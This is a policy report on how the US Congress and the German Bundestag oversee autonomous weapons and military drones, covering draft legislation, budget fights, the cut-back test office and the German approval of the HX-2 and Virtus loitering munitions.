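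A notice under section 1061 must be unclassified, though the Pentagon may add a classified annex. It must give the reason for the waiver, the weapon concerned and how long the waiver should last. Because the notice can arrive a month after the waiver, troops may already be using the weapon when Congress learns of the waiver. The Pentagon does not have to send another notice if it extends the waiver, but Basumallik and colleagues want Congress to require one.

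Outsiders cannot confirm that the Pentagon has met the deadlines that have passed. As of 30 June, three months after the Steering Committee was due, no public document showed whether the Pentagon had created it. Senator Jim Banks had asked Hegseth in March for a staff briefing on the plans within 60 days. The law does not require the department to announce the committee, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence that it missed the date. The section 1533 briefings and the section 1513 progress report go to congressional committees, whose members can tell whether they received them but seldom say so publicly.

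### What Coons and Reed proposed

Coons and Reed presented their bill partly as a response to the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. The Office of Sen. Chris Coons' *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (2026) mentions attempts to "blacklist" AI companies that insisted on limits. But the opening clause of the bill, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, would make it the Pentagon's policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI under continuous human oversight.

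The bill's most demanding clause would require operators to keep a way to disengage or deactivate any deployed system that shows unintended or illegal behaviour. Directive 3000.09 is looser, because a drone without a radio link can comply by stopping itself. The bill's requirement would be a problem for the army whose drones lose their link in the last kilometre, because it wants autonomy for the moments when nobody can reach the drone to switch it off.

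The bill makes an exception that lets the defence secretary use a weapon without continuous human monitoring after finding it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives that have passed review. The secretary must then notify the congressional defence committees and wait 30 days, and an objection from any one of them blocks the exception. Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026) quotes a memo that describes the idea as human override "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold". The bill sets no numerical threshold and only compares the weapon with supervised alternatives, so the standard would be low if those alternatives were poor.

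This clause would let a few legislators refuse an individual weapon before its use, a power Congress otherwise lacks, but it may not be enforceable. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress can overturn executive decisions only by passing a law, so a secretary could argue that a committee's objection has no legal force. The secretary might obey anyway, because the same committees decide on the department's budget and powers.

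Approvals would also expire after three years under the bill, and the weapon would then need a new review. Weapons that the services had earlier declared exempt from the directive would need one too. The bill does not exempt semi-autonomous weapons as a class, so Anduril's Altius might need a review even with a button that the operator must press before each attack, if its recognition software counts as an "artificial intelligence capability". The hypothetical drone whose update let it pick its own target would need extra tests, because the test office can order them for any new operating state. However, the bill treats a "substantially similar variant" of an approved system as approved, and a program manager would be tempted to describe the updated drone that way.

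The bill is weaker than the directive in several places. The directive currently requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. Under the bill, the under secretary for research and engineering would verify the weapon alone before development, and would only have to consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs before fielding. The current under secretary is Emil Michael, whose office already runs Maven. The Arms Control Association writes that the committee's version would codify the directive's review, which would keep the other approvers. If the committee copied the bill on this point, only the under secretary could refuse a weapon, whereas any of three officials can today.

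The same under secretary could waive the updated legal review before fielding in response to a real conflict or for a "compelling national interest". Under the directive, by contrast, waiving the senior reviews leaves the legal review in place. The bill permits the new waiver "for longer than one year", which may be a drafting error for "no longer than one year". The bill would also exempt the weapons on its exemption list from its requirements on human judgment and testing, whereas the directive exempts weapons only from senior approval.

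It is also unclear whether the bill covers Maven. The review applies to any "artificial intelligence capability", which would include a program that proposes targets. But the bill exempts "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". A Pentagon lawyer could argue that Maven is such a system, and the most widely used targeting software in the American military would again go unreviewed.

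Coons and Reed's bill also does not settle the old question of what "appropriate levels of human judgment" means. It sorts weapons into two tiers, those that pose little or no risk to human life if they fail and those that pose more. The Office of Sen. Chris Coons' *RAIDA One Pager* (2026) presents these tiers as a way to scale human oversight. But the bill's review rules for weapons are the same for both tiers and do not say what a person must do in either.

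### The Senate and House drafts

The Senate committee combined the Coons-Reed language with a phrase from Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. The House instead told the Pentagon to write most of the policy itself.

| Subject | Senate committee draft | House bill |
|---|---|---|
| Human responsibility | "Appropriate levels of human judgment", and designs that let commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility" | Pentagon updates its policy within a year, with procedures to identify the responsible commander or operator |
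| Shutdown | Operators can intervene or end an attack; a fail-safe allows manual control | Policy must identify who is responsible for ending the use of force |
| Testing | The independent test office must ensure that systems work in realistic conditions against an adapting enemy | No counterpart reported |
| Incident records | A repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses; records of how systems selected targets | A program to report, track, analyse and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities |
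| Nuclear launch | AI may not decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon | No counterpart reported |

The House provision on responsibility would help investigators after an accident, because they would know whose decision to examine. But it would not require changes to the weapon. A brigade could field a drone that nobody can recall after launch and still comply by naming a captain as responsible for it.

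The two chambers agree most closely on incident records. The House Armed Services Committee put its program in section 1501, in the cyberspace part of the bill. The Senate's requirement to keep the data and logic behind each target selection goes further. If Maven had been under such a rule in February 2026, investigators could have checked whether it presented the school in Minab to an officer and what it showed about the age of the record. Congress could have requested that specific entry. The rule would not have prevented the strike, and the public would probably still not have seen the answer.

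The testing provisions are harder to judge from the text alone, because the Senate would give the Pentagon's independent test office a large new job in the same year that the administration proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds.

The Senate draft leaves out some of the boldest proposals, such as the ban in Gillibrand's bill on using AI to target nuclear weapons as well as to decide whether to launch them. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the draft also does not directly address the directive's waiver, so it is unclear whether the deputy secretary could still use it once the rules became law.

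On surveillance, the Coons-Reed bill would forbid the Pentagon to use AI to monitor, track or profile people in the United States without a warrant, "regardless of the origin of the data used", which seems to cover Anthropic's worry about records the government already holds. But the same clause exempts "activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law", so an agency that considers its searches lawful could continue them. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports a similar ban in the committee's draft, which the Arms Control Association finds less specific than other Democratic senators' proposals.

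Support for some kind of rule extends beyond the Democrats. On 17 July the Republican representative Tom Barrett joined the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs to introduce a bill requiring human judgment in lethal strikes. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that it would exempt missile defence. The House committee had approved its NDAA six weeks before the bill was introduced, and the full House voted five days after, so the bill's best remaining chance is probably to influence the negotiators. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, was still urging Congress in October to include guardrails in the final text.

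### Which provisions bind

Reporting requirements are the easiest to pass but do the least by themselves, because notifying Congress about a weapon does not block it. They can still make officials hesitate to grant a waiver they would have to defend at a hearing, and they give Congress the facts to write stronger law. For Directive 3000.09, Congress required explanations of changes in the fiscal 2024 act, annual reports in the fiscal 2025 act and notices of waivers in the fiscal 2026 act. After three years of these requirements, legislators should know how the directive works in practice, though the public still does not.

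When Congress mandates a framework, as it does in section 1533, the Pentagon must produce a document but decides what goes in it. A framework that every existing system passes would satisfy the law. Congress can complain at the briefings it receives after each milestone, but it would have to pass another law to raise the standard.

A standard written into statute is stronger, but how much it adds depends on the wording. If Congress enacted only the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", the Pentagon would apply it as it does now. A duty to give operators a way to switch a weapon off is much more useful, since an engineer can check whether a design complies. The nuclear ban is just as clear, but it forbids something American officials have said they do not intend to do.

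Enforcing even a clear standard would fall to the Pentagon's own lawyers and the congressional committees, because a private citizen would struggle to sue over a weapon whose design is secret, and the villagers it might hit live abroad. Most officials follow a plain statute once a lawyer points it out, so such a standard would stop careless violations and probably some deliberate ones.

Bans on spending are the most binding requirements Congress can set. Section 215 of the fiscal 2026 act is a typical example. It continues a ban on research funding that applies if a participant receives support from an organisation on a Pentagon list, as AAU's *Provisions of Interest from the Final FY26 NDAA Conference Agreement* explains. A finance officer can check a name against a list without judging whether the research is dangerous. Finance officers also have a personal reason to be careful, because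 they can be penalised for paying out money that Congress has barred.

Congress also restricts smaller sums to press officials to act. A limit on travel money affects the official who is late with a report and takes nothing away from troops. The contents list of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the committee's fiscal 2027 draft, includes two limits on travel money for the under secretary for research and engineering. Another section limits the Air Force secretary's travel until a briefing on a laboratory project, and section 802 withholds funds until the Pentagon reports on its software-buying process and revises it. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, notes that the draft contains many restrictions on officials' travel that last until they meet set objectives.

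Neither chamber is reported to have attached such a condition to its autonomous weapons rules, for example by withholding money until the defence committees receive the test results. The Pentagon would object, with some reason, that a missing report could then keep a needed weapon from troops under fire. Congress could address this by allowing a waiver limited to 90 days and one named weapon, much narrower than the directive's waiver for "urgent military need".

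### Does a statute on AI go out of date too quickly?

A common objection to detailed statutes is that AI changes faster than Congress can amend them. Basumallik and colleagues think this partly excuses Congress for leaving performance thresholds out of section 1533. A law that fixed the required accuracy of image-recognition software in 2022 would have been of little use for language models that plan operations. Officials would still have had to comply and spend time on tests that no longer measured the main danger.

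The objection is much weaker for rules that remain sensible as models change, such as requiring a person's decision before a nuclear launch, a record of why software selected a target, or a check of a program's tests by someone outside it. Congress can leave numbers and technical definitions, which age quickly, to the Pentagon while specifying who must sign off and who must see the results. Congress also passes an NDAA every year, which gives it a regular chance to fix a rule that has gone wrong.

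Basumallik and colleagues suggest adding a sunset clause to stricter rules, so that they would expire after one or two years unless Congress renewed them. Commanders could then report what had caused trouble, and members would have to review the rules. This could make a strict standard easier to pass, because sceptics would know it was temporary.

The drawback is that a sunset helps the safeguard's opponents, because the safeguard would lapse without a vote if the two chambers disagreed about renewing it or ran out of time. That risk is real in a year when the Senate could not bring its own defence bill to the floor. The three-year limit on approvals in the Coons-Reed bill avoids the problem because the weapon's approval expires while the duty to review the weapon remains. If officials did nothing, the Pentagon would need a new decision.

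## The Autonomous Warfare Command: money and authority for US military drones

While Congress drafted rules for autonomous weapons in 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was putting the military's drone programs under fewer people. On 30 September, he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in a speech at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) reports that it would be the 12th combatant command. The Pentagon had already asked for nearly $55 billion for an existing drone group. Hegseth can set up much of the command by memo, but only Congress can supply the money, and its committees have offered a small fraction of it.

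### From Replicator to a combatant command

The Pentagon has tried before to field cheap drones in large numbers. In August 2023 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, which was to deliver thousands within two years. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) later took over that work. Senate budget documents call it the Defense Autonomous Working Group, so anyone tracing its funding has to search for both names.

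In April 2026 Hegseth said the Pentagon would create a drone command one level below a full combatant command, similar to the Joint Special Operations Command. Defense One's *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft policy bill would go further and allow a command led by a four-star general, an idea partly inspired by Ukraine's separate drone service. A committee staff member told Breaking Defense (2026) that the proposal followed years of debate about how to centralise drone operations, and expected the command to eventually hand the job of building drone forces to the services.

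Hegseth next changed who buys the drones. At the start of July he ordered the creation of a new post, the direct reporting portfolio manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems, according to *Under new management* (Williams, 2026). The manager answers to the department's leadership rather than to one of the services, which probably gives the Army, Navy and Air Force less say over which drones they get.

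After the September speech, a team called Project Agincourt began to plan the command. Its chief executive is Owen West, a former Goldman Sachs energy trader who took leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit. Its chief operating officer is Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL who led the development of uncrewed systems. Both report directly to Hegseth. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes the one-page schedule they issued on 30 November:

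- by 4 December 2026, send guidance to the forces and tell the services to set up careers in robotics;
- by 31 December, confer with Congress about the command's powers to buy equipment and act like a service;
- by 7 January 2027, send Trump the Pentagon's choice of commander;
- by 1 October 2027, reach initial operational capability, meaning that the command can begin work.

Under the memo, the command's mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and to win "the cost exchange", which means destroying things that cost the enemy more than the drones cost the United States. None of the reported deadlines concerns testing or legal review.

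A single command could still make drones safer by applying one standard of evidence to every drone and keeping one record of failures. Each service now judges test results in its own way. But Hegseth will presumably judge the command on how many drones it fields and how soon, and enforcing a strict standard would delay deliveries.

### What Hegseth can do without Congress

The president seems able to create the headquarters itself without new legislation, though Vincent writes that a new combatant command needs authorisation in statute. Under section 161 of title 10, the part of the US legal code on the armed forces, the president establishes combatant commands through the defence secretary and must notify Congress within 60 days. Trump re-established Space Command that way in December 2018. Other parts of Hegseth's plan do require Congress to act.

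| Step | Who must agree |
|---|---|
| Establish the command | The president, who then notifies Congress |
| Appoint a four-star commander | The president nominates; the Senate confirms |
| Lend the command some of the secretary's powers | The secretary |
| Give it lasting powers of its own to buy equipment | Congress, by statute |
| Give it money | Congress, in a spending law |

Hegseth promised the command "service-like authorities". The main precedent is Special Operations Command, which Congress created in 1986 and gave its own budget and the power to buy specialised equipment. The Senate's draft would give the drone command some of these powers. Staff told reporters that it would have "limited acquisition authorities" and special powers over testing, to let it experiment with new weapons. However, the Senate Armed Services Committee describes its text as "permitting the establishment"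 of a command, and Tim Kaine, a Democratic senator who supported the amendment, called it "permissive, not mandatory".

West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress passes no legislation, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Hegseth can give the commander powers that the law assigns to the defence secretary, such as the power to direct a program, but not powers that Congress gave to someone else. He also can't create a budget account, and a later secretary could take back anything he delegated.

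Hegseth is using the same approach with the top civilian for special operations. He wants to give that official the rank of a service secretary, which Congress must approve, but he has already ordered internal steps to increase the office's power, according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026).

Congress could write a testing duty into the command's founding law if it created the command by statute, but it would not have that chance if Hegseth built the command through delegation. He could even give the commander a role in approving autonomous weapons, because Directive 3000.09 lists the officials who review them, and the department can reissue that directive.

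The Senate still has to confirm the commander. Senators could hold up the nominee until the Pentagon promised, for example, to send them test results for each new drone. This would give them leverage for a few weeks, but the promise would not be legally binding, and an acting commander could start work in the meantime.

### The $55 billion request

About $1.1 trillion of the Pentagon's 2027 budget request is discretionary money, which Congress provides through annual appropriations, according to the Congressional Research Service. The other $350 billion, which budget documents label "mandatory", would come from a reconciliation bill. Reconciliation is a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. The armed services committees write the defence part of such a bill, so the appropriations committees lose their normal control over it.

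Jules Hurst, then the Pentagon's acting comptroller, said the department chose reconciliation to get one-time increases for certain items and "more flexibility on when we obligate those funds", meaning when it commits them to contracts. The reconciliation part contained nearly all the money for a program called Drone Dominance and most of the money for DAWG. The money for the better-known drone aircraft was in the ordinary budget.

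| Program, in billions of dollars | Ordinary request | Reconciliation request | House appropriators' draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAWG | About 1 | Over 53 | 1 |
| Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which fly alongside piloted fighters | 2.58 | None | 2.54 |
| MQ-25 Stingray, a Navy refuelling drone | 1.75 | None | 1.75 |
| MQ-9 Reaper and similar Marine Corps drones | 0.77 | None | 0.80 |
| MQ-1C Gray Eagle, an Army drone | 0.06 | None | 0.30 |

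DAWG had $225 million in fiscal 2026, so the request would have multiplied its budget by about 240. Joni Ernst, the Republican who chairs a Senate Armed Services subcommittee, raised the increase at a hearing on 19 May. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* quotes her warning that the Pentagon was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace that Directive 3000.09 "was not designed to contemplate".

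Appropriators mainly objected to the method of funding. *‘A terrible risk’* (Novelly, 2026) reported in June that Senate appropriators doubted another defence reconciliation bill would pass. The House Appropriations Committee's draft that month matched only the ordinary request for DAWG, according to its *Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026). The draft also gave $1.4 billion to a task force that defends against small drones.

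The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own draft on 16 November. Mitch McConnell, who chairs the defence subcommittee, said that deterring America's adversaries was "bigger than one-time surges of cash". The draft moves nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation request into the ordinary budget. It includes an additional $3 billion for DAWG and an additional $2 billion for the counter-drone task force, according to the committee's *Defense, 2027*. The extra DAWG money is about 6% of what the Pentagon requested for the group through reconciliation.

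The Senate Appropriations Committee gave practical reasons in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. Almost a year after Congress passed the 2025 reconciliation law, the Pentagon had obligated only half of the defence money in it. When Congress misses its deadline for a new budget, a stopgap law normally extends ordinary funding but not reconciliation funding. Companies are also less likely to build factories for a customer whose funding may not be renewed.

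By November, Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, was saying the $350 billion bill was "not going to happen". He thought a smaller bill might be possible to cover the costs of operations in Venezuela and Iran. If the final laws resemble the drafts, Congress will have turned down roughly $50 billion for military drones, for reasons that have little to do with safety.

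Emil Michael, the research under secretary, had suggested that money could also come from cutting traditional weapons. *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails* (Freedberg, 2026) quoted him in June as asking how many "exquisite weapons" the department would give up for "low-cost autonomous weapons". Congress would probably resist a trade on that scale. The House bill already bars the Pentagon from ending several older programs, including the Black Hawk helicopter, and raises the request for Gray Eagles fivefold.

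### How to follow one drone through the budget

A congressional staff member who wants to know how much the Air Force plans to spend on testing its Collaborative Combat Aircraft would find the program in both the R-1, which lists research, and the P-1, which lists purchases. The House appropriators' draft includes $2.54 billion for the program, of which $977 million would buy aircraft. The remaining $1.56 billion or so would therefore be mostly for research.

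The staff member then looks up each line in the Air Force's justification books, the volumes in which a service explains its budget request. For a purchase, the books normally give the quantity, unit cost and delivery schedule. For research, they describe past and planned work and break down the cost by category, including testing. The staff member can compare this year's test budget with last year's and ask the Air Force about any drop. But the books do not normally state how often the software is allowed to misidentify a target or what happens if it fails a test. Those details would be in test plans and contracts.

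Members of Congress can change the requested amount based on what they find. The House Armed Services Committee proposed authorising $2.44 billion for the program, $140 million less than requested, while the Senate Armed Services Committee accepted the full amount.

Even specialists sometimes cannot trace the Pentagon's budget requests. The Pentagon reported requesting $13.5 billion for defences against hypersonic missiles, but the Congressional Research Service could not identify all the budget lines behind that figure and left the program out of its table. The Pentagon also failed its ninth audit this year and expects to pass one in 2028.

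Reconciliation money is harder to follow after Congress approves it. The Pentagon's spreadsheets list reconciliation requests by line, but in the 2025 law Congress assigned money to broad purposes and particular weapons, without the usual explanatory statement linking each sum to a budget line. If Congress had provided $53 billion for DAWG in the same way, the group would have received 20 times the Collaborative Combat Aircraft request with much less explanation of how to spend the money.

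### A smaller office for independent tests

The same budget request would cut funding for the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation by two-thirds. Congress created this office in 1983 because members suspected that the services tested their own weapons too leniently. The director reports to the defence secretary and to Congress. By law, the largest weapons programs, and any others the director designates, cannot go into full production until the director reports whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon works in combat conditions.

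An order from Hegseth in May 2025 had already cut the office by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, and ended its contractor support. He said an internal review had found redundant work that no law required, and he expected to save more than $300 million a year. Senator Jack Reed called the decision reckless and warned that the office might no longer be able to oversee critical programs.

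Hegseth's argument has some merit. Each service has its own test organisation, so the director's staff partly check work that other testers have done. A two-year review is also of little use for a drone whose software changes every month. But unlike the director's staff, the service testers answer to the chiefs who want the weapon. The office has overseen more than 200 programs at a time. If it had to do that with 46 people, including managers, each would have to cover more than four programs, some as complex as an aircraft carrier. The staff would probably have to accept many of the services' results without checking them.

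Congress has not yet decided how much money the test office will get in 2027. The House appropriators' summary lists $506.3 million for the Pentagon's inspector general but gives no figure for the test office. The Senate's policy bill would give the office extra work on autonomous weapons without dedicated funding.

The Senate bill would also give the new drone command its own testing powers. Soldiers who will use a drone are good judges of whether it is easy to launch or keeps losing its signal, but they are less likely to look for faults that would delay a weapon they need. If the command's testing powers replaced the director's, no tester outside the chain of command would examine the drone before full production.

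### How appropriators attach conditions

Besides setting amounts, appropriators can restrict how the Pentagon uses the money, including by banning spending unless a condition is met. For example, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats, the House bill bars the Air Force from retiring F-15 fighters unless the defence secretary certifies that replacements will keep the affected units at full strength. A testing condition on drone production could take the same form.

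They can also reserve part of a larger sum for one purpose. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) gives the Army National Guard about $11.5 billion for personnel and sets aside $42.2 million of it for a partnership program with foreign militaries. A similar clause could reserve $40 million of the drone money for independent tests. The appropriations bill could also withhold part of a program's money until a report arrived, as the Senate's policy bill would over software buying.

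Congressional committees usually put more detailed instructions in the reports that accompany a bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2026* tells the Pentagon that the language in the committees' reports "should be complied with". Officials usually obey, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1993 that instructions in a report do not legally bind an agency unless Congress puts them in the law itself.

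Finally, Congress limits how much money the Pentagon can move after the budget becomes law. The House bill would cap general transfers between accounts at $3 billion. Annual spending laws typically allow such transfers only for unforeseen needs of higher priority, and never for an item that Congress has refused to fund. The Pentagon customarily asks the defence committees to approve large transfers, but it can proceed if they refuse. In March 2019 it shifted $1 billion towards a border wall over the objections of two House committees.

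In the November draft, Senate appropriators make it a condition that drone money be spread across the services to keep drones "a Joint Force priority", while Hegseth is trying to bring drone programs under a single headquarters. If the condition survives, the new commander will need the cooperation of service officials who control much of the money. Those officials could refuse to pay for a drone because they consider it unreliable, but they could just as easily do so to protect a favourite aircraft.

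The committee's published account of the drone money mentions no test, reliability standard or rule on human control. The draft adds reporting requirements, but their stated purpose is to get budget details to Congress sooner. Senator Chris Coons could ask for more as the senior Democrat on the defence appropriations subcommittee.

### How flexible money avoids conditions

Suppose the final spending law for 2027 bars the Pentagon from buying a strike drone in quantity until independent testers have checked its software. Appropriators normally apply such a rule only to "funds made available by this Act", so the Pentagon could still buy the drone with money from another law.

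The Autonomous Warfare Command may have money that stays available longer than usual. The 2025 reconciliation law included funds for small drones and gave the Pentagon until September 2029 to obligate them. Congress typically provides research money for two years and money to buy aircraft for three. The longer officials can wait to obligate funds, the more likely it is that the committee members who asked about a program will have left the committee.

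Congress could also put conditions in a reconciliation law, but the procedure makes this difficult. Under the Senate's Byrd rule, any senator can object to a provision whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to its policy purpose, and supporters then need 60 votes to keep it. A requirement to test a drone's target recognition would be open to that objection. Supporters could reply that the requirement only sets terms for spending the money, and they might win, but a majority in a hurry would be tempted to leave it out.

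Transfers are a smaller problem. Under the House's $3 billion cap on transfers, the Pentagon could replace only about 6% of the reconciliation money it wanted for DAWG, even if it used the full amount for drones. But $3 billion is more than the entire request for Collaborative Combat Aircraft, and would buy many small drones. If Congress had set aside money for testing in a report but not in the law, officials could also move it to production within the same account.

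Senate appropriators have moved drone money into the annual bill, which makes it easier to attach a safety condition because they can review the program and change the terms every year. They could apply the condition to funds from "this or any other Act" so that the Pentagon can't avoid it by using money appropriated earlier.

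## Germany's strike drones: a parliamentary committee that approves each large contract

The budget committee of the Bundestag, Germany's national parliament, votes on individual contracts, whereas American appropriators vote on sums of money, which officials can sometimes replace with money from another law. The German defence ministry needs the committee's approval before signing any contract worth more than €25 million. On 25 February 2026 the committee voted on the first purpose-built attack drones for the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces. They were the HX-2 from Munich-based Helsing and the Virtus from Berlin-based Stark Defence.

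Both are loitering munitions, which circle over an area before diving into a target and exploding. According to Defense News (2026), software analyses the sensor data and proposes targets, a human operator clears one for attack, and the drone then locks on and tries to ram it.

### The 25-million-euro rule

The rule is a parliamentary practice, usually traced to a 1981 committee decision, and is not part of the constitution. The defence ministry has a strong reason to follow it because it needs the same committee members' support for its budget every year. According to Xpert.Digital, the defence ministry sends its case for a purchase to the finance ministry, which writes the proposal that members receive.

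The Bundestag's *Tagesordnung 30. Sitzung* (2026), the agenda for the committee's February meeting, went out six days beforehand. Its 25 items include the files of former chancellor Gerhard Schröder, shipping subsidies and a bill on the census. The drones were items 10 and 11, and one of the two proposals was marked as restricted. The same five members, one from each parliamentary group, were responsible for both drone proposals and the other six defence items, which ranged from a ship's missile to a helicopter's sonar. Members probably had the drone papers for longer than six days, because by 10 February the Financial Times had already seen documents submitted to the committee.

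The committee can approve a proposal with or without conditions, postpone it or reject it. It cannot negotiate with the company, but it can send the ministry back to do so. In spring 2026 members stopped a purchase of tank containers because the price had roughly doubled, according to Großwald's *Bundestag Budget Committee Pauses EUR 262.67 Million Tankcontainer Procurement* (2026). They also refused to let the ministry buy fuel containers from a single supplier without competition, as Großwald's *Bundestag Budget Committee Clears Four Bundeswehr Procurements, Including F123 Anti-Submarine Systems* reports.

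Recent laws to speed up procurement have not changed the €25 million threshold. A Bundestag committee report on one of these laws mentions higher limits for Bundeswehr orders from August 2025, but those limits concern how the ministry awards contracts, not which contracts go to parliament. Table.Media's *25 million euro threshold* (2025) reports that the head of the procurement office, Annette Lehnigk-Emden, reopened the debate about the threshold that August. The budget committee was still using the threshold in November 2026, when it approved five more projects worth about €2.5 billion, according to hartpunkt's *Haushaltsausschuss billigt fünf Rüstungsvorhaben im Wert von 2,5 Milliarden Euro* (2026).

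### From trials to a contract

Calibre Defence reports that the committee that approves the contracts had itself pressed for strike drones in 2025, for the armoured brigade that Germany is stationing in Lithuania. The Bundeswehr announced two test contracts on 17 April 2025, according to Fiorenza, in *Bundeswehr is procuring HX-2 loitering munition, Helsing confirms*. Soldiers were to test the drones while the companies were still developing them.

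That autumn, the Virtus missed twice at a British exercise in Kenya and twice more in Germany. Two weeks before the vote, DroneXL (2026) reported that one drone had missed by more than 150 metres and crashed into woodland. Stark replied that it believed in "disciplined experimentation and rapid iteration" (Militarnyi, *Drone startup Stark clarifies reports on UK and German army trials*).

Helsing's HX-2 drone did well in Germany but had problems in Ukraine. UAS Vision's *Ukraine Holds Off New Helsing HX-2 Drone Orders After Setbacks* summarises a Bloomberg report on an internal German military presentation of 20 November 2025. According to the presentation, several drones failed to take off, and some lacked promised AI functions, which were to include navigation, finding targets by sight and guidance in the final approach. The German ministry said its leadership had not reviewed or approved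 the document, according to Particle.news' *Ukraine Reportedly Pauses Orders for Helsing HX-2 Drone*. Helsing disputed the account and said the unit that tested the HX-2 had asked for over 1,000 more, according to Militarnyi's *WELT*.

In December General Carsten Breuer, the head of the Bundeswehr, rejected claims that the drones performed poorly. Kohanets and Frolova report in *Bundeswehr Moves on $1.04 Billion AI Drone Order After 90% Hit Rate* that he put the probability of destroying a target above 90% for both models. A second article by DroneXL (2026), published on the day of the vote, gives several of the competing figures.

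| Drone | Where | Reported result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtus | Kenya and Germany, autumn 2025 | No hits in four attempts | DroneXL |
| HX-2 | Germany, October 2025 | 17 successful flights out of 17 | DroneXL |
| HX-2 | Ukraine, 2025 | About 25% of launches successful | Particle.news |
| HX-2 | Ukraine, under Russian jamming | 36% hit rate, which Helsing denies | DroneXL |
| Both | Later German tests, by December 2025 | Hit probability above 90% | Kohanets and Frolova |

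These results measure different things, and the samples are small. A drone that fails on one flight in ten would still complete 17 flights in a row about one time in six. The Virtus figures are harder to explain by luck. If Virtus had had a nine in ten chance of hitting its target in the autumn, the chance of four misses in a row would have been one in 10,000. Either Stark improved it a great deal in a few weeks or the later tests were easier.

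The Bundeswehr's own planning is more modest than Breuer's figure. It apparently expects at least 25% of the drones to hit in combat, according to a photo caption in hartpunkt's *Näher an die Truppe* (2026). At 25%, it needs four drones for each hit. A planner can use the figure to work out how many to buy, but it does not show what would happen to the other three, which might be shot down, fall in a field or hit the wrong vehicle.

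### What the committee changed

The ministry proposed first orders of about €268 million for each company. Options for further orders could have raised Helsing's contract to €1.46 billion and Stark's to €2.86 billion. Resilience Media reports that the number of drones was blacked out in the documents the Financial Times obtained, so outsiders could not calculate the price per drone.

The committee approved both first orders but limited each contract to €1 billion, which cut the possible total from €4.3 billion to €2 billion. The ministry needs a new vote to go above the limit. StratPost's *German MPs Approve €540M Drone Buy* adds that the ministry must report on the purchases before parliament approves more. The ministry may buy drones in series only after they pass qualification, the Bundeswehr's full set of tests, according to Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but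 Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026). The contracts let the government cancel them if a company fails those tests.

In their proposal, the lawmakers warned of "billions in de facto budget commitments over a long period of time" without parliamentary control. The left-wing newspaper junge Welt gives another reason for the limit: new defences or tactics can make a drone obsolete within months. Both are good reasons to buy in stages, but neither concerns the risk of drones hitting the wrong target.

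Stark signed its contract soon after the vote. Its announcement (STARK, 2026) promised several thousand drones within two years of successful qualification and praised the "performance, accuracy and reliability" of the Virtus in joint tests. In September the company still described the deal as a €2.9 billion framework. Großwald's *STARK Says the First Virtus Deliveries Go to the German Brigade* (2026) points out that this figure does not appear in the Bundestag's record. Perhaps the contract kept its original ceiling and the committee limited only how much of it the ministry may use.

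### The dispute over Peter Thiel

Much of the public argument before the vote concerned Peter Thiel, one of Stark's investors. Thiel is an American billionaire who supports President Trump and co-founded Palantir, the company that builds Maven. The Green member Jeanne Dillschneider said that Thiel "openly rejects our democracy" and that the government could not explain how much influence he had at Stark. Her colleague Sebastian Schäfer, one of the five members responsible for the drone proposals, demanded details of Stark's ownership.

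Stark replied that Thiel owned less than 10% and had no special voting rights. Defence Minister Boris Pistorius told reporters that a stake of that size gave Thiel no insight into the company's operations, and he accepted a written commitment from Stark. The lawmakers' proposal did not mention Thiel. The Greens objected, but as an opposition party they lacked the votes to stop the purchase.

Ownership can affect safety, since an owner with access to a drone's software might influence updates or learn its weaknesses. But the published objections were about Thiel's politics and influence, and a change of investor would not have improved the Virtus's ability to recognise a tank.

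### Did members examine human control?

The committee meets in private and one of the two drone proposals was restricted, so members may have asked about human control without anyone reporting it. The conditions that became public cover money, reports and qualification. The anti-militarist research group IMI complained before the vote that there was hardly any political debate about buying this type of weapon, only about whether the drones worked. IMI opposes the purchase on principle, but the press coverage supports its complaint.

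Industrial policy also played a part. Andreas Schwarz, the Social Democrats' lead member on the defence budget, said "We want to treat everybody equally" and expected the same spending plan for a third supplier, Rheinmetall. Rheinmetall had failed to produce a working demonstrator for the earlier tests. The committee approved its drone on 15 April, according to Janes. Schwarz argued that with three suppliers the government could direct later money to the best drone. That plan is reasonable if members see test results good enough to compare the drones.

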